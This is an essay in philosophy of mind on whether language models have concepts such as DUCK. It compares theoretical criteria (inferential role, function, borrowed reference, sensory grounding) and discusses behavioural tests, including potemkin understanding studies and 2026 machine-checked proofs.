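
In the table, a behaviourist holds that an agent's behavioural dispositions settle which concepts it has, and a functionalist holds that functional role inside the agent settles this. Externalists hold that facts outside the agent matter, but they disagree about which ones.

| Case | Behaviourist | Functionalist | Externalist | Interpretationist |
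|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine and Aunt Bertha | Both have DUCK | Only Aunt Bertha has it | Outside facts alone do not decide | Both have it, if only behaviour counts |
| "Gavagai" | No fact about which concept the speaker has, if Quine is right | Internal states may decide | Causes may help, but a duck's parts are causes too | No fact, if the rival interpretations are equally good |
| Twin Earth | Same concept | Same concept | Different concepts | Different, if the interpreter considers what is in the pond |
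| Arthritis patient | Same concept | Same concept | Different, if community usage matters | Depends on the weight given to community usage |
| Swampman and Davidson | Both have DUCK | Both have it | Only Davidson has it, if history is required | Dennett's criterion credits both; Davidson credits only himself |
| Zombie and conscious twin | Same concepts | Same concepts, and usually the same experiences | The zombie may borrow phenomenal concepts from conscious speakers | Same concepts, if nothing an interpreter could use separates them |

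## What the criteria say about language models

Suppose a language model trained only on text outputs that eiders are ducks and decoys are not, and can explain why a duck's feathers stay dry. Several criteria settle whether this model has the concept DUCK without any experiment. The model has DUCK if having the concept means assenting to the right inferences, but lacks it if having the concept means telling ducks from other birds, unless sorting descriptions of birds counts. It also lacks DUCK if Prinz is right that concepts are copies of perceptual representations. Fodor's criterion can't be applied until someone settles whether the model can think.

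Researchers disagree too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Some of the arguments depend on how developers trained the model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages. Developers first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its replies, which turns it into a chatbot.

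### Meaning from relations alone

In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus listens in on two people talking through an undersea cable. It learns to predict what they will say and uses "coconut" as they do. But it has never come across a coconut and could not pick one out from a set of objects. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone.

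In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that this assumes reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an online record. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill argue that its referents cannot determine the concept. They think its meaning comes mainly from its relations to concepts such as PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. For example, when credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew straight away that they could use them to buy stamps.

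Under this functional role criterion, a model's concepts depend on how its internal states relate to each other, so nobody can tell which concepts it has just from its architecture, its training text or the task it learned. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model the right relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Physicists similarly worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon, which gravity had produced. Mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of only one. These examples suggest that intuition is a poor guide to what a model could learn from text, though they do not prove that text is enough.

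The postage stamp is a favourable example because whether something is a stamp depends on how people use it. Relations among a thinker's internal states may not be enough for DUCK, however, as the example of the birds on Twin Earth suggests. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not others. They also do not claim that models capture human concepts perfectly. Their argument therefore supports crediting the model with part of what DUCK requires.

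Critics doubt that a model's states have even this part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the patterns inside a model do not resemble the processing that conceptual role theories describe. Millière and Buckner add that statistical associations may only simulate inferences. "Duck" often occurs near both "bird" and "orange", but only the first pairing reflects an inference that someone with the concept DUCK should draw. They also note that Block's version of a conceptual role runs from sensory input to behaviour, and that a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. Piantadosi and Hill think the question is empirical, and that models' success at tasks that depend on relations between concepts already gives a partial answer.

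### What a system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposed a criterion in 2021 that depends on a system's function. His argument compares a medical chatbot, which asks users about their symptoms and advises them what to do, with a model that only predicts text:

1. To have the concept RASH, a system must be able to represent rashes and to combine that representation freely with others.
2. What a system represents depends on what it has to keep track of to do its job.
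3. The medical chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with the user, so it has to keep track of the user's rash.
4. The text predictor's job is to continue text in a likely way, so it only has to keep track of words.

The chatbot could therefore have RASH, unlike the text predictor. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that advised farmers about sick ducks could have DUCK.

Butlin argues that such a chatbot could share our concepts without ever having had a headache or seen a duck, because people also get many of their concepts from one another. The chatbot could accept correction from users who know more than it does. It could also detect things through what people say. For example, if one of its internal states becomes active whenever users report a headache, that state tracks headaches.

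Butlin argues that text predictors could answer many factual questions correctly just by representing which sentences are common, so their correct answers don't show that they keep track of more than words. He adds that we should expect them to repeat common misconceptions. Using a text predictor to answer questions also doesn't change its function, just as propping a door open with a dictionary doesn't change what dictionaries are for.

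Millière and Buckner warn that learning by predicting text doesn't mean a model can do nothing else. Keeping track of the situation a text describes might be a good way to predict the text. But this doesn't fully answer Butlin, whose argument is about what a system's states are supposed to do, not only what they happen to do. A better answer, which Millière and Buckner attribute to earlier work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that the second stage of training supplies the missing function. People rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and the truth of an answer about ducks depends on facts about ducks. Training then preserves the internal states that help to produce the preferred answers.

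Butlin was writing about GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020. The systems most people use now are closer to the medical chatbot, and many also accept images, use tools and act as agents that carry out tasks in several steps. On Butlin's criterion, these additions do not all have the same effect:

- **Images** give a model a new source of information about ducks, but not a new function. A model that had only learned to predict captions would still have the job of producing likely words.
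- **Tools** make no difference if someone merely connects them to a finished text predictor, because the tools played no part in shaping it.
- **Training as an agent** can make a difference. If developers reward a model for correctly counting the ducks on a reservoir, it has to keep track of ducks to succeed.

Millière and Buckner similarly report that, according to the argument about the second stage of training, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for representing the world. On this argument, whether a model represents the world depends on how it learned. A judge applying Butlin's criterion would therefore need the training records as well as the model.

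Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks this view leads to absurd results. Suppose a base model is already so good at conversation that the second stage of training leaves all its weights unchanged. The chatbot is then identical to the base model, but on this view only the chatbot understands language. If people share copies of both online, some copies will understand language and others will not. In another example, one company trains a copy of a model to avoid sexism, another trains a copy to be socialist, and the resulting models happen to be identical. It would be strange if the same answer from each meant something different.

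Anyone who denies that Swampman has thoughts already accepts that exact duplicates can differ because of their histories. A defender of Butlin could add that training can give a state a function by preserving it, just as natural selection can preserve a trait without changing it. So Søgaard's objection shows that the criterion is awkward for software, where exact copies are common, but does not refute it.

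### Borrowing reference from people

Søgaard sorts the views in this debate into five positions. They differ on whether models grasp the relations between pieces of text, which Søgaard calls inferential semantics, and on whether the models' words also refer to things in the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Reference to the world? |
|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
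| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among things |
| Reference through communication | Yes | Yes, because the model gets its words from people who use them to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only if the model has learned from conversations with people |

Bender and Koller hold the first position in the table, Piantadosi and Hill the second, and Butlin the last. Søgaard thinks the first position is hard to maintain, because models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to generalise.

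Søgaard supports reference through structure by pointing out that researchers have matched up the internal states of models of different languages and extracted bilingual dictionaries without being given any translations. This is good evidence that the models share a structure, but it does not show that any of them refers to anything outside itself. Søgaard therefore distinguishes weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims empirical support only for weak reference.

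Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use an example to defend the view that speakers can refer to something by getting its name from others. Lucy first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable website, which says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so what Lucy says is false, but it is still about Peano. She got the name from people who use it to refer to him, and that seems to be enough for her to refer to him too. A language model also gets its words from people who use them to refer, so its word "duck" could refer to ducks even if the model has never had contact with one.

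Søgaard objects that this makes reference too easy. A model whose training went badly might learn only that capital letters often follow full stops, yet its words would come from the same people. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights might both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", one because it associates doors with slamming and the other because it associates them with Benny. The first seems to understand the sentence better, but both have the same links to the people who wrote the text. Søgaard therefore favours a sixth position, that reference depends on both internal structure and links to other people. Structure more naturally explains how colour words refer, and links to other people more naturally explain how names do.

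A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that their claim is about reference, not understanding, but this limits what the claim can show about concepts. The clerk who copies crate labels does not need the concept DUCK to write a word that refers to ducks. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related criticism that externalism does not explain what internal organisation would let borrowed reference guide a model's behaviour. A model's links to people could help settle which concept it has, but only if something inside the model is a concept.

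Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this debate starts in the wrong place. They begin with what anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". They argue that anything that understands a question knows what the words mean, and that anything that reliably answers correctly knows things and so believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. If they are right, it can believe that ducks float, so it has the concept DUCK.

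Critics say that ChatGPT can't talk about Paris because its words lack the right connection to the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that it evidently can talk about Paris, so its words must have whatever connection is needed. People knew they could talk about Paris long before anyone had a theory of how words refer, and every such theory is still disputed. Cappelen and Dever also give much more weight to billions of real conversations than to a few people's reactions to the odd story about the octopus.

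This is a reasonable reply to anyone whose case rests on a disputed theory of reference. But Block's look-up machine would also seem to understand questions, and Block holds that it has no thoughts. The number of conversations is weaker evidence than it seems, because fluent text could give every user the same impression whether or not the model understood anything. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not look-up machines, since they produce text that does not appear in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This makes the impression of understanding harder to dismiss, but it does not establish what produces that impression.

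### Does thought need senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines another common argument against language models:

- Language models lack sensory capacities.
- Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
- So language models lack genuine thought.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers distinguishes three things that senses usually involve: input from outside, rich sensory experience, and representations that work more like pictures than like words. Text is input, so even a text-only model has a sense if input alone is enough, but it may have none if a sense requires experience.

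The second premise implies that a being that has never been able to sense cannot think. Chalmers tests this by imagining a "pure thinker", which has neither senses nor mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, in which a man comes into existence floating in empty space. The man sees nothing and cannot feel his limbs, but he would still affirm that he exists. Because Avicenna's man has senses, even though he is not using them, Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no inputs at all, which thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

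We can apparently imagine a thinker with no senses without contradiction, so Chalmers takes one to be possible unless someone finds a reason why it is not. The best-known arguments against it rely on claims that are too strong. Prinz, for example, holds that all human concepts have a sensory basis, but Chalmers thinks the evidence supports this only for some of them. Even if it were true of all human concepts, other kinds of thinker might be different. Externalism is similarly limited, because WATER may require contact with the outside world but TWO does not seem to.

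Chalmers admits that these arguments are far from conclusive. Thinking might have a hidden nature, as water does, that connects it with the senses. But defenders of the second premise have not shown that it does, and the argument against language models depends on that premise.

Even if pure thinkers are possible, they might not be able to think about ducks. Chalmers says a pure thinker could have concepts such as I, CAUSE and AND, but arguably not WATER. The same presumably applies to DUCK. At best, a pure thinker could have a description that happened to fit ducks.

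Adding language changes this. Chalmers imagines a pure thinker that can also understand and produce text. After receiving enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, as people can think about someone they have only read about, and it could think about ducks in the same way. This relies on the idea that a thinker can borrow reference from other people, so the case that it has DUCK is only as strong as the case for that idea. Chalmers still thinks that a thinker without senses could have RED only partially, as Mary does in her black-and-white room, so it would not fully grasp what it means for a drake's head to be green.

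Chalmers finds it puzzling how accepting images could fill these gaps. An image reaches a model as a sequence of numbers, much as text does. If someone wrote out all the information in an image file as text, a powerful text-only model might process it almost as well. It is hard to see why this small difference should give one model sensory concepts and not the other. Perhaps neither model has them, or perhaps images play a different functional role inside the model that accepts them. Chalmers tentatively prefers a third answer, that text-only models could have sensory concepts too.

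In OpenAI's tests, versions of GPT-4 with and without images got similar scores on standard exams. So if images gave a model the full concept RED, an exam might not reveal it. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses does not show that a language model cannot think, not that any language model does think.

### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words mean nothing because the model does not intend anything by them. Their argument has five steps:

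1. A speaker's intentions help to settle what an ambiguous word means. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. What she said is false, even if everyone thinks she meant the cricket bat.
2. All words need intentions, because any set of sounds or marks could have endlessly many interpretations. A speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one language. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean part of a car.
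3. These intentions can be implicit. Sita need not think about conventions, as long as her thought about a bat explains why she said "bat".
4. Language models do not have even implicit intentions of this kind, because they only process and predict tokens, the pieces into which a program splits text.
5. So their outputs are meaningless, although readers treat them as if they had meaning.

Someone could accept what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about Sita but deny that meaning always requires an intention. If an intention selects one of a word's two existing meanings, it does not follow that the word would have no meaning without it. A photocopied book is still meaningful, for example, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves the meaning of an existing text, whereas a language model produces new text. They also cite the philosopher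 Saul Kripke, who held that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Without that intention, they might be using the name for something else, such as a pet aardvark.

Millière and Buckner report two answers to Kripke's requirement. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that people can pass on reference by mechanical repetition, with no intention needed. Neither answer easily explains how models can introduce new names, such as names for parts of a picture they have made from typed characters. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that we could credit models with intentions if doing so best explains their behaviour.

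A different reply to the claim that all words need intentions is that a model's text follows the conventions of English because the model learned from people who follow them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. Because a model that learned from that community could have the same weights and outputs as one that learned from English speakers, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. But an externalist would expect this result, as with the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth.

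Allowing implicit intentions makes the argument more plausible for people but makes it harder to rule out intentions in models. If Sita needs only an internal state that is about bats and explains her words, a model might have one too. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, which is also the most relevant to concepts. Someone who talks in their sleep may not mean anything by "duck", but they still have the concept DUCK.

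Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the fourth step partly by saying that tokens often do not correspond to meaningful words, and that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. The second claim is true only before the first layer. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer revises a token's activations using the surrounding text, so "bat" can have different activations in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket.

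Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and infer that it has no way of knowing that its data are language. But the range of data a network can process concerns its design before training, not what a particular network has learned. They add that models learn only to predict tokens, so any beliefs the models have must be about tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against this inference. We would have to examine trained models to find out whether the fourth step is true.

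Their objection to conceptual role theories is stronger. Suppose a model follows the rules for AND. An electrical circuit can have the same structure, if its output is on only when both its inputs are on, but its activity has no meaning. So a model that follows the rules has the concept AND only if it is combining thoughts or statements that can be true or false. This is a good objection to any theory on which structure alone is enough. But a brain's activity could also share its structure with something meaningless. If links to the world or a history of learning give the brain's activity its meaning, they might do the same for a model's.

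### Concepts as an interface

An account based on human psychology sets a different kind of requirement. According to Machery's (2026) review of Shea's 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats concepts as labels in working memory that connect two kinds of thinking. One is general reasoning, which combines concepts according to rules. The other uses special-purpose systems, such as those for vision, movement and emotion. For example, the concept DUCK lets someone who is deciding whether to keep ducks reason that ducks are birds and that birds need shelter. It also lets them picture the ducks in the garden and imagine the noise, which might make them less keen on the idea.

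In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher applies this account to language models. A concept must be able to plug into special-purpose systems and use them to simulate a situation, which Fisher calls "plug-and-playability". Language models cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they cannot simulate doing so, and Fisher concludes that they fail this test for having concepts. Fisher also says that they seem to have nothing like long-term memory and instead work out a likely continuation afresh each time. The second point is less convincing, because a model's weights stay the same between conversations and could store information about lavender.

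In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies that connecting to special-purpose systems may be typical of human concepts without being necessary for having a concept. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in different ways. A rich definition could require everything in his account of human thinking, including working memory, attention and the ability to monitor one's own thoughts. A minimal one might require only the ability to combine representations freely, which would include young children and perhaps some animals and computer systems. Shea still thinks people differ deeply from current chatbots, which do not combine the two kinds of thinking as people do.

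Newer systems might meet more of the rich definition. Shea says developers can add images and video, and that a model connected to a robot might count as using knowledge of movement. Even a text-only model might have a special-purpose system for colour, if it has learned which colours resemble which. But these special-purpose systems might also have to contribute to one connected picture of a situation, and Shea leaves open whether computers will soon be able to do this.

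Machery raises a problem with applying the rich definition. Thinking about cats can lead someone to picture a cat, but also to think about poetry. Shea needs to explain why the picture is part of the information that CAT gives access to and the thoughts about poetry are not. Without an explanation, a judge cannot say which special-purpose systems a model would need for DUCK. The narrow definition, which is close to Evans's generality constraint, avoids this problem. Under the narrow definition, a model that cannot picture a duck could still have the concept if it can represent ducks and combine that representation freely with others.

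## What behavioural tests can show

A judge can observe how an agent sorts pictures, answers questions and carries out tasks, but not whether it represents ducks. Passing a test for the concept DUCK is weak evidence if agents without the concept would pass too, so the test's designer has to think of ways to pass without it and block as many as possible.

### Building a test for DUCK

| What the test includes | Example | Shortcut that now fails |
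|---|---|---|
| New instances | Photographs of ducks that the agent has never seen | Remembering which picture went with which answer |
| Near misses | A goose, a grebe and a wooden decoy | Responding to one cue, such as webbed feet |
| Inferences | Told that a "blorp" is a kind of duck, does the agent expect blorps to lay eggs? | Attaching the label without knowing what follows from it |
| New combinations | Could a duck hide in a violin case? | Storing whole sentences or scenes |
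| A new task | An agent that has only named ducks has to design a pen for them | A routine that works for one kind of question |

*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates why tests need new instances with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. But EQUATION can answer for any time, while LOOK-UP can answer only for the times in its table.

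Near misses have to share the cue the tester suspects the agent of using. A goose would expose an agent that looks for webbed feet, but the tester would need a decoy to expose one that looks for a duck's outline. The test also needs odd-looking ducks, such as ducklings and moulting adults, because an agent that rejected everything unusual would get every near miss right.

Inference questions are most useful when the agent could not have come across the answer. No text mentions blorps, so an agent that expects them to lay eggs must infer this from what it knows about ducks. New combinations test the generality constraint in the same way.

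A tester can also check the test itself by removing the information an agent should need to pass it. Winograd schemas, for example, are sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. According to Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a model might choose "roof" over "tree" as the thing that needs repairing only because people write more often about repairing roofs. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense. The language model RoBERTa still gave the supposedly right answer at least 60% of the time, so its success on the original sentences was weaker evidence of understanding than it had seemed.

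Newer models do well on some tests of transfer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made up of unfamiliar tasks, and 90.4% on the second. The third version requires a model to explore unfamiliar settings, and AI systems had solved six of its 25 public environments. These results count against the idea that models can only repeat what they have memorised, but abstract puzzles do not test whether a model has the concept DUCK.

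Failing a test can also mislead. Millière and Buckner point out that something unrelated to the ability in question may cause a failure. An agent that cannot design a pen for ducks might have the concept DUCK but know nothing about fences.

### Pigeons and infants

Animals and infants cannot answer questions, so researchers have to rely on how they respond to pictures. In *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons* (1988), Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons to peck one of four keys depending on whether a photograph showed a cat, a flower, a car or a chair. The pigeons might have memorised the individual photographs instead of learning the categories. A few years earlier, Vaughan and Greene had found that pigeons could learn which of 320 slides led to food even when the slides had nothing else in common.

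Bhatt and colleagues therefore tested the pigeons on photographs they had never seen. The birds chose the right key for 81% of the old photographs and 64% of the new ones, where guessing would have given 25%. Memory for individual photographs cannot explain the 64%, although the difference between the two scores suggests it helped with the old ones. But cats, flowers, cars and chairs look very different from one another. A pigeon that pecked the "cat" key for anything furry would have done just as well, because the test included no other furry animals, such as foxes.

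In 1993, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz tested whether infants aged three and four months distinguish cats from dogs, a similar category. They showed the infants 12 photographs of cats, two at a time for 15 seconds per pair, and then a new cat beside a new dog. The infants looked longer at the dog. Because infants tend to look longer at things that seem new to them, this suggests that they had grouped the cats together and noticed that the dog did not belong.

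The infants might simply have preferred looking at dogs. To exclude this, the researchers needed to show that infants who saw dogs first would then look longer at a cat. They did not find this at first, when the infants had seen a varied set of dogs, but they did find it with infants who had seen a more uniform set. This rules out a general liking for dogs. It also suggests that the infants were responding to how much the pictures varied. Dogs differ so much in appearance that a cat can fall within their range.

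In later work, Quinn and Eimas found that infants could tell cats from dogs by the animals' heads alone. The infants had spent only 90 seconds looking at cats, so they may have formed the grouping during the experiment. The study is good evidence that very young infants can sort by appearance, and their behaviour would satisfy a sorting criterion for CAT. The study does not show that they expect anything of a cat beyond how it looks.

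### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept, and whether the same exam works for a language model. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example or statement as correct or incorrect. One interpretation, f*, is the right one. Because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, a small set of questions can be enough to exclude all of them:

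A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with f* on everything.

Suppose the only mistakes people made about ducks were including grebes and leaving out ducklings. Correct answers to one question about a grebe and one about a duckling would then show that a person has the concept, so the two questions would form a keystone. A language model might answer both correctly but deny that sleeping ducks are ducks, a mistake that no person makes. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages that were only façades. If models can make such mistakes, passing a test designed for people may not show that a model has the concept.

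In the main experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two from DeepSeek, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to apply a concept it had defined correctly.

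| Task | What the model had to do | Overall error rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether something was an example of the concept | About 28%, where guessing would give 50% | 24% to 33% |
| Generation | Produce an example that met certain conditions | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | Change something so that it became an example or stopped being one | 40% | 29% to 52% |

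The paper reports a classification rate of 55% after doubling the errors so that 100% corresponds to guessing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o was inconsistent about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2% of the time. An agent that always counts coots as ducks may have a concept slightly broader than DUCK, but if it calls a coot a duck on one occasion and not on the next, there is less reason to think it has either concept.

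In another test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers. Its grades contradicted its answers about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But a contradiction could come from a slip in reasoning instead of a misunderstood concept. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it. The model may have miscounted the generations, which is easy to do even for someone who knows what a cousin is.

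The essay *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise a definition they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. This is a serious problem for the claim that no human would answer as the models did, though the essay's author doubts that people would fail as often. The essay also criticises the study for doubling its rates, but it halves the figures for all three tasks when the study doubled only those for classification.

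Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about definitions by simulating a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. It predicted later success only slightly better than a definition alone. This makes the choice of definitions less likely to explain the gap, but it does not show how people would compare.

### Similar tests on later models

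The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. More recent studies have tested related abilities, but with different questions.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each. For example, the original definition of a hyperparameter is a variable that defines the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and the false version leaves out "of a neural network". They gave both versions to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Opus 4.6 was instead too lenient, and often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it.

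If the test had included only incorrect definitions, the stricter models would have looked like experts. But a model that rejects too many definitions may still understand the terms, because asking whether a definition is correct encourages it to look for faults. Asking which of two versions of a definition is better would remove that bias.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) also found a gap between describing a strategy and carrying it out. It tested two models on a game in which competing sellers choose where to position themselves. Depending on the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, but carried one out in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7% to 26% of cases. However, both models are small, and neither described the correct strategy reliably.

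Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on some slightly altered versions of familiar tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) altered stories that test whether a reader can tell what a character falsely believes. The models failed completely on only two kinds of alteration. In one altered story, the character writes a misleading label himself, so it should not fool him. A model answered wrongly, then corrected itself when asked to explain. If a follow-up question is enough to produce the right answer, the first answer was poor evidence that the model lacked the concept.

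### What machine-checked proofs show

In late 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. One settled the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation over the complex numbers maps some line into itself. The problem was whether something similar holds in infinite dimensions, namely whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

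The answer is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found a counterexample on 14 November, and that Anthropic published it in a five-page paper on 2 December. Claude built the operator as the limit of simpler operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. While working on the proof, it had read OpenAI's construction for an easier problem. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of the operator separate, but Claude linked copies of the same block by small perturbations.

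Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, verified this one. No program checks that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to compare the two. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) made this comparison and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors also tested a version without the requirement that subspaces be closed. That version is false, and the proof no longer worked.

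Under an inferential criterion, having CLOSED SUBSPACE means being prepared to draw the right inferences about closed subspaces. The proof is strong evidence that Claude meets this condition. It combines many such inferences in a way that nobody had written down, so Claude could not have copied it. Lean could have helped by rejecting invalid steps, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. If each of 50 steps had ten valid options and only one led to the proof, an agent choosing at random would succeed on average once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts.

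A proof that follows a published argument is weaker evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and, as Anthropic explains elsewhere, follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s. Claude had to fill in a great many inferences, but people had already worked out which ones would lead to the result.

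It can also be hard to say which agent deserves the credit. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Levent Alpöge said he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Chen and colleagues recommend saying whether a claim about understanding concerns a model alone or a model together with the people guiding it. A joint proof shows that the pair can draw the right inferences, but not how far Claude could have gone alone.

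A follower of Peacocke would also want to know why Claude accepted each step, which Lean does not record. Fodor would deny that having the concept consists in drawing the inferences, but he could still accept the proof as evidence that Claude can think about closed subspaces.

We can learn much less from these results about whether an agent has the concept DUCK. Axioms settle what counts as a Hilbert space, so an agent that reasons correctly from them has little else to get wrong, but there are no such axioms for ducks. Lean would accept a proof that all ducks have feathers from "all ducks are birds" and "all birds have feathers", but it would accept the same proof if "duck" meant grebe. A concept of ducks has to be connected to ducks, perhaps through perception or through other people's words, and a proof cannot show that connection. The inferences people draw about ducks also have exceptions,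 and an agent has to know which ones matter. For example, ducks can fly, but ducklings cannot.

### Unfamiliar patterns of success and failure

The January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* proposed evaluating AI systems with methods developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. Its main claim was that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. It also suggested that these patterns point to features of human thought that earlier research overlooked and that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

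The abstract does not specify the patterns, but defining a rhyme scheme and then failing to rhyme would be a plausible example. Another might be a model that proves a hard theorem but explains it badly, though this is less convincing because human mathematicians also write bad papers. In August 2026, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written".

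If the claim is right, it matters most for how we test models. People who can define "duck" can usually recognise one and say whether it lays eggs, because they learn these things together. A tester can therefore ask a person a few questions and assume they have the related abilities. With a model, the tester would have to check each ability separately.

It is less clear that an unfamiliar pattern of abilities counts against having a concept. A blind person who has only read about ducks also has an unusual combination of abilities, but still seems able to think about ducks. The talk's suggestion would have to be that an agent needs certain abilities together to have a concept at all. The generality constraint is one version of that idea. A model that could define "duck" but not use the word in any other sentence would fail it. A model that used the word well in most sentences but made strange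 mistakes in a few would be a borderline case, and developers might remove those mistakes in the next version.

### The problem of training on human text

Familiar patterns are also hard to interpret in a language model, because it learned from text that people wrote and might describe things as they do whether or not it had the relevant concepts. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of agents with the concept DUCK would describe ducks as people do. Among agents that lacked the concept and had never had any contact with people, perhaps 1% would do so by chance. If an agent with no such contact gave a human-like description, the probability that it had DUCK would rise from 50% to about 99%. But if 80% of language models without DUCK would give a similar description, the same evidence would raise the probability that a model had the concept from 50% to only about 53%.

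Even human-like mistakes are weak evidence of a concept, since the training text contains them too. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers train models to produce text like ours, so the likeness is weaker evidence than it would be if it had arisen some other way.

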